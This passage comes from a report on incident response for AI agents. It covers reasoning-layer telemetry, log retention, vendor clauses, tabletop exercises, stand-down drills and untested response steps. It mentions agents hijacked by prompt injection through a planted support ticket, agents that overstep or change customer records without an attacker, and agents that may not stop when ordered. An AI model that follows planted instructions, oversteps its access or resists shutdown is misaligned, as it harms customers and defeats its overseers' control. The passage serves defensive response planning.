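Participants thought that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and identities can miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. They wanted telemetry from the "reasoning layer", meaning records of what the agent read, decided and called. This complicates Parnes's third objection but doesn't refute it. An identity log would show Merrow that somebody had read 280 customer records, but only the agent's trace would show the planted ticket that caused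 it. A company needs both, and it needs the identity log most when the vendor won't hand over the trace.

The participants also saw a conflict that the playbooks mostly ignore. Investigators want prompts, outputs and tool calls, but those records can be full of customers' personal information, according to MeriTalk. A support agent's history is in effect a second copy of part of the customer database, so following the advice to keep logs longer gives a thief more to steal. One way to reduce the problem is to keep the calls, identifiers and times for at least six months but delete the full text sooner, with a way to suspend deletion when an alarm goes off.

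Vendors were another weak point. Model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control the records and the means of repair under contracts that don't specify whether they have to share them. ExecutiveGov lists the clauses that participants asked for, including audit rights, incident notices and commitments to preserve evidence. SC Media's commentary on testing contracts adds a useful one, which its title calls a retrospective right. If an evaluator learns three months later that its set-up was faulty, it should be able to tell each customer whether that customer's tests ran on the faulty version. The same clause would suit any company that runs agents for others. It could have helped Drift's customers in August 2025, when they had to work out for themselves which connections were at risk.

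NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 and is considering changes to its guidance on sharing threat information. It also wants a standing community of interest to run workshops and tabletop exercises, and a task group to study how to monitor and contain agents. It has set no deadlines, so companies have reason to write their own procedures now. In its announcement, NIST also promises work on responsibilities across "model developers, deployers, and users", a list that still leaves out organisations like Services Australia.

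### Whether the old lifecycle still holds

The workshop report warns that response lifecycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Many people doing this work draw a milder conclusion. Saul calls the four phases proven in the NIST abstract quoted in the first section. The White House's AI Action Plan asks the government to fold AI into existing incident response doctrine, according to *AI Incident Management*, a talk by NIST officials Raunak and Cihon (2026). NIST, NSA and CISA tie their practices point by point to the existing Cybersecurity Framework.

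One argument for breaking with the old routine is that automated attacks and failing agents may move faster than human responders. Conventional response now has this problem too. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA issued guidance in early December for government agencies and critical infrastructure that face AI-driven attacks. In those attacks the intruder uses the agent, and the defender might not use agents at all.

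The conventional response phases change little for a stolen key. The team revokes the key to contain the theft, looks for what the thief left behind, and gives the legitimate programs a new key, much as CISA did. The same phases apply to a hijacked agent, but the team quarantines an email or a memory entry as well as an account, and it tests the repair by replaying the attack.

The old routine works worst when an agent oversteps without an attacker. There is no intruder to remove, and restoring the approved configuration can bring back the fault, as it would have at the university lab. The team has to change the design before it restarts the agent. The milder view is therefore right about the sequence of phases and most of the steps, but wrong about recovery after a control incident, which needs its own procedure.

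### Exercises and results

Conventional incident response has at least some published tests of whole organisations. In August, CISA described two tests in which its staff simulated attacks on critical infrastructure operators at their request (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). At one operator, the testers broke into several workstations and extended their control across the domain (the group of machines and accounts that the organisation manages together), and the security team never noticed. At the other, the security team caught and isolated the first attempt. The testers had to start again as if they were already inside, and the team still intercepted some of their activity.

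Tests of two organisations can't show whether having a playbook helps, and the two differed mostly in detection. But the tests do show that the conventional benchmark is uneven. Agent playbooks could be tested the same way, with somebody playing the attacker and somebody else recording what the defenders do.

The published exercises for agents do not include results. *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a discussion exercise from the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, is the closest to the decisions discussed here. In it, a fictional 35-person company sells booking software to hotels, and its support agent starts changing records belonging to 19 customers. The agent's credential can read and write every customer's data. It should have expired after 90 days, but nobody had added it to the rotation list. The cause could be the agent itself, an outsider with the credential, or a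 customer who manipulated the agent through a support ticket, and the players have to act before they know which.

The scenario has roles for the chief executive, the heads of engineering and product, the support lead and two engineers, one of whom owns the agent. It has no role for a lawyer or a representative of the company that hosts the model. A team that borrows the scenario should add both, since vendor duties are among the thinnest parts of the playbooks.

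In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, presented a similar exercise at NIST's workshop. It was a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Such sessions can reveal that two managers each thought the other could approve a shutdown, but they can't test whether the shutdown works.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are no longer doing anything. The drill should involve agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. This is more demanding than the shutdown test described in the section on restarting, which used one agent and a sub-agent. By the calculation used earlier for replays, ten clean drills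 in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

AIR, the system in which an agent writes itself a rule after an incident, is the closest thing to a tested response procedure for agents. It runs inside the agent's loop, where it also checks for signs of an incident and directs the agent to contain and repair the damage with the agent's own tools. In the tests described earlier, Xiao and colleagues report success rates above 90% for detection, containment and repair too.

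That setting is very different from the one a company's response team works in. AIR has the agent clean up after itself, which is reasonable when the agent has made a mistake but unwise when an attacker is steering it. Restoring a deleted file also differs from cutting off an attacker who has a copy of the credential. Nobody in such a test has to find out which other programs use an account, call a vendor at night or accept a missed billing run. Based on the results, software might be able to handle some of the first few minutes of response to simple errors, but the tests don't show whether people should revoke credentials before or after investigating.

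### What nobody has tested

Several steps in the path that Merrow followed have some experimental support, and others rest on argument alone.

| Part of the path | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a hold before revoking | Timings from real intrusions, which show how fast a hold must be | A comparison with revoking at once |
| The order of the five questions | None | Teams that take them in different orders |
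| Limits of 15 minutes for Nakash's steps and two minutes for SC Media's lookup | Their authors' judgement | Timed attempts by ordinary teams |
| The rule for how long to delay | Arithmetic | Real figures for the cost of outages and exposed records |
| The order for collecting evidence | Habit from ordinary investigations | Measurements of how soon agents' sessions disappear |
| Revoking, then blocking at each service | Small controlled tests by Zhu and Wang and by Liu and colleagues | Tests across the commercial services that a company uses |
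| Restarting after repeated replays | AIR, and the statistics of repeated trials | Attackers who change their wording |

The order of the questions is the part most open to doubt. Identity comes first because the answer tells the team whether a hold on the agent is enough, and dependents come second because an unused credential is easy to cancel. The third question, about data leaving, could reasonably go first instead. The order hardly matters if the hold works, since nothing gets worse while the team thinks. But if the hold has failed without anyone noticing, the intruder can keep acting during the ten minutes the team might spend listing dependents.

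A trial could settle this fairly cheaply. An industry group would give many teams the same simulated incident. The cause would be hidden from them and chosen at random from theft, hijacking and overstepping. Half the teams would revoke at once, and half would apply a hold and work through the questions. In some runs the hold would fail without the teams knowing. The organisers would count the records exposed, the minutes of outage, and how many teams correctly identified the cause.

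A trial comparing teams that hold first with teams that revoke first would take more teams than one company has. If 90% of the teams that held first found the cause and 50% of those that revoked first did, about 20 teams on each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true figures were 70% and 50%, the trial would need more than 90 teams on each side.
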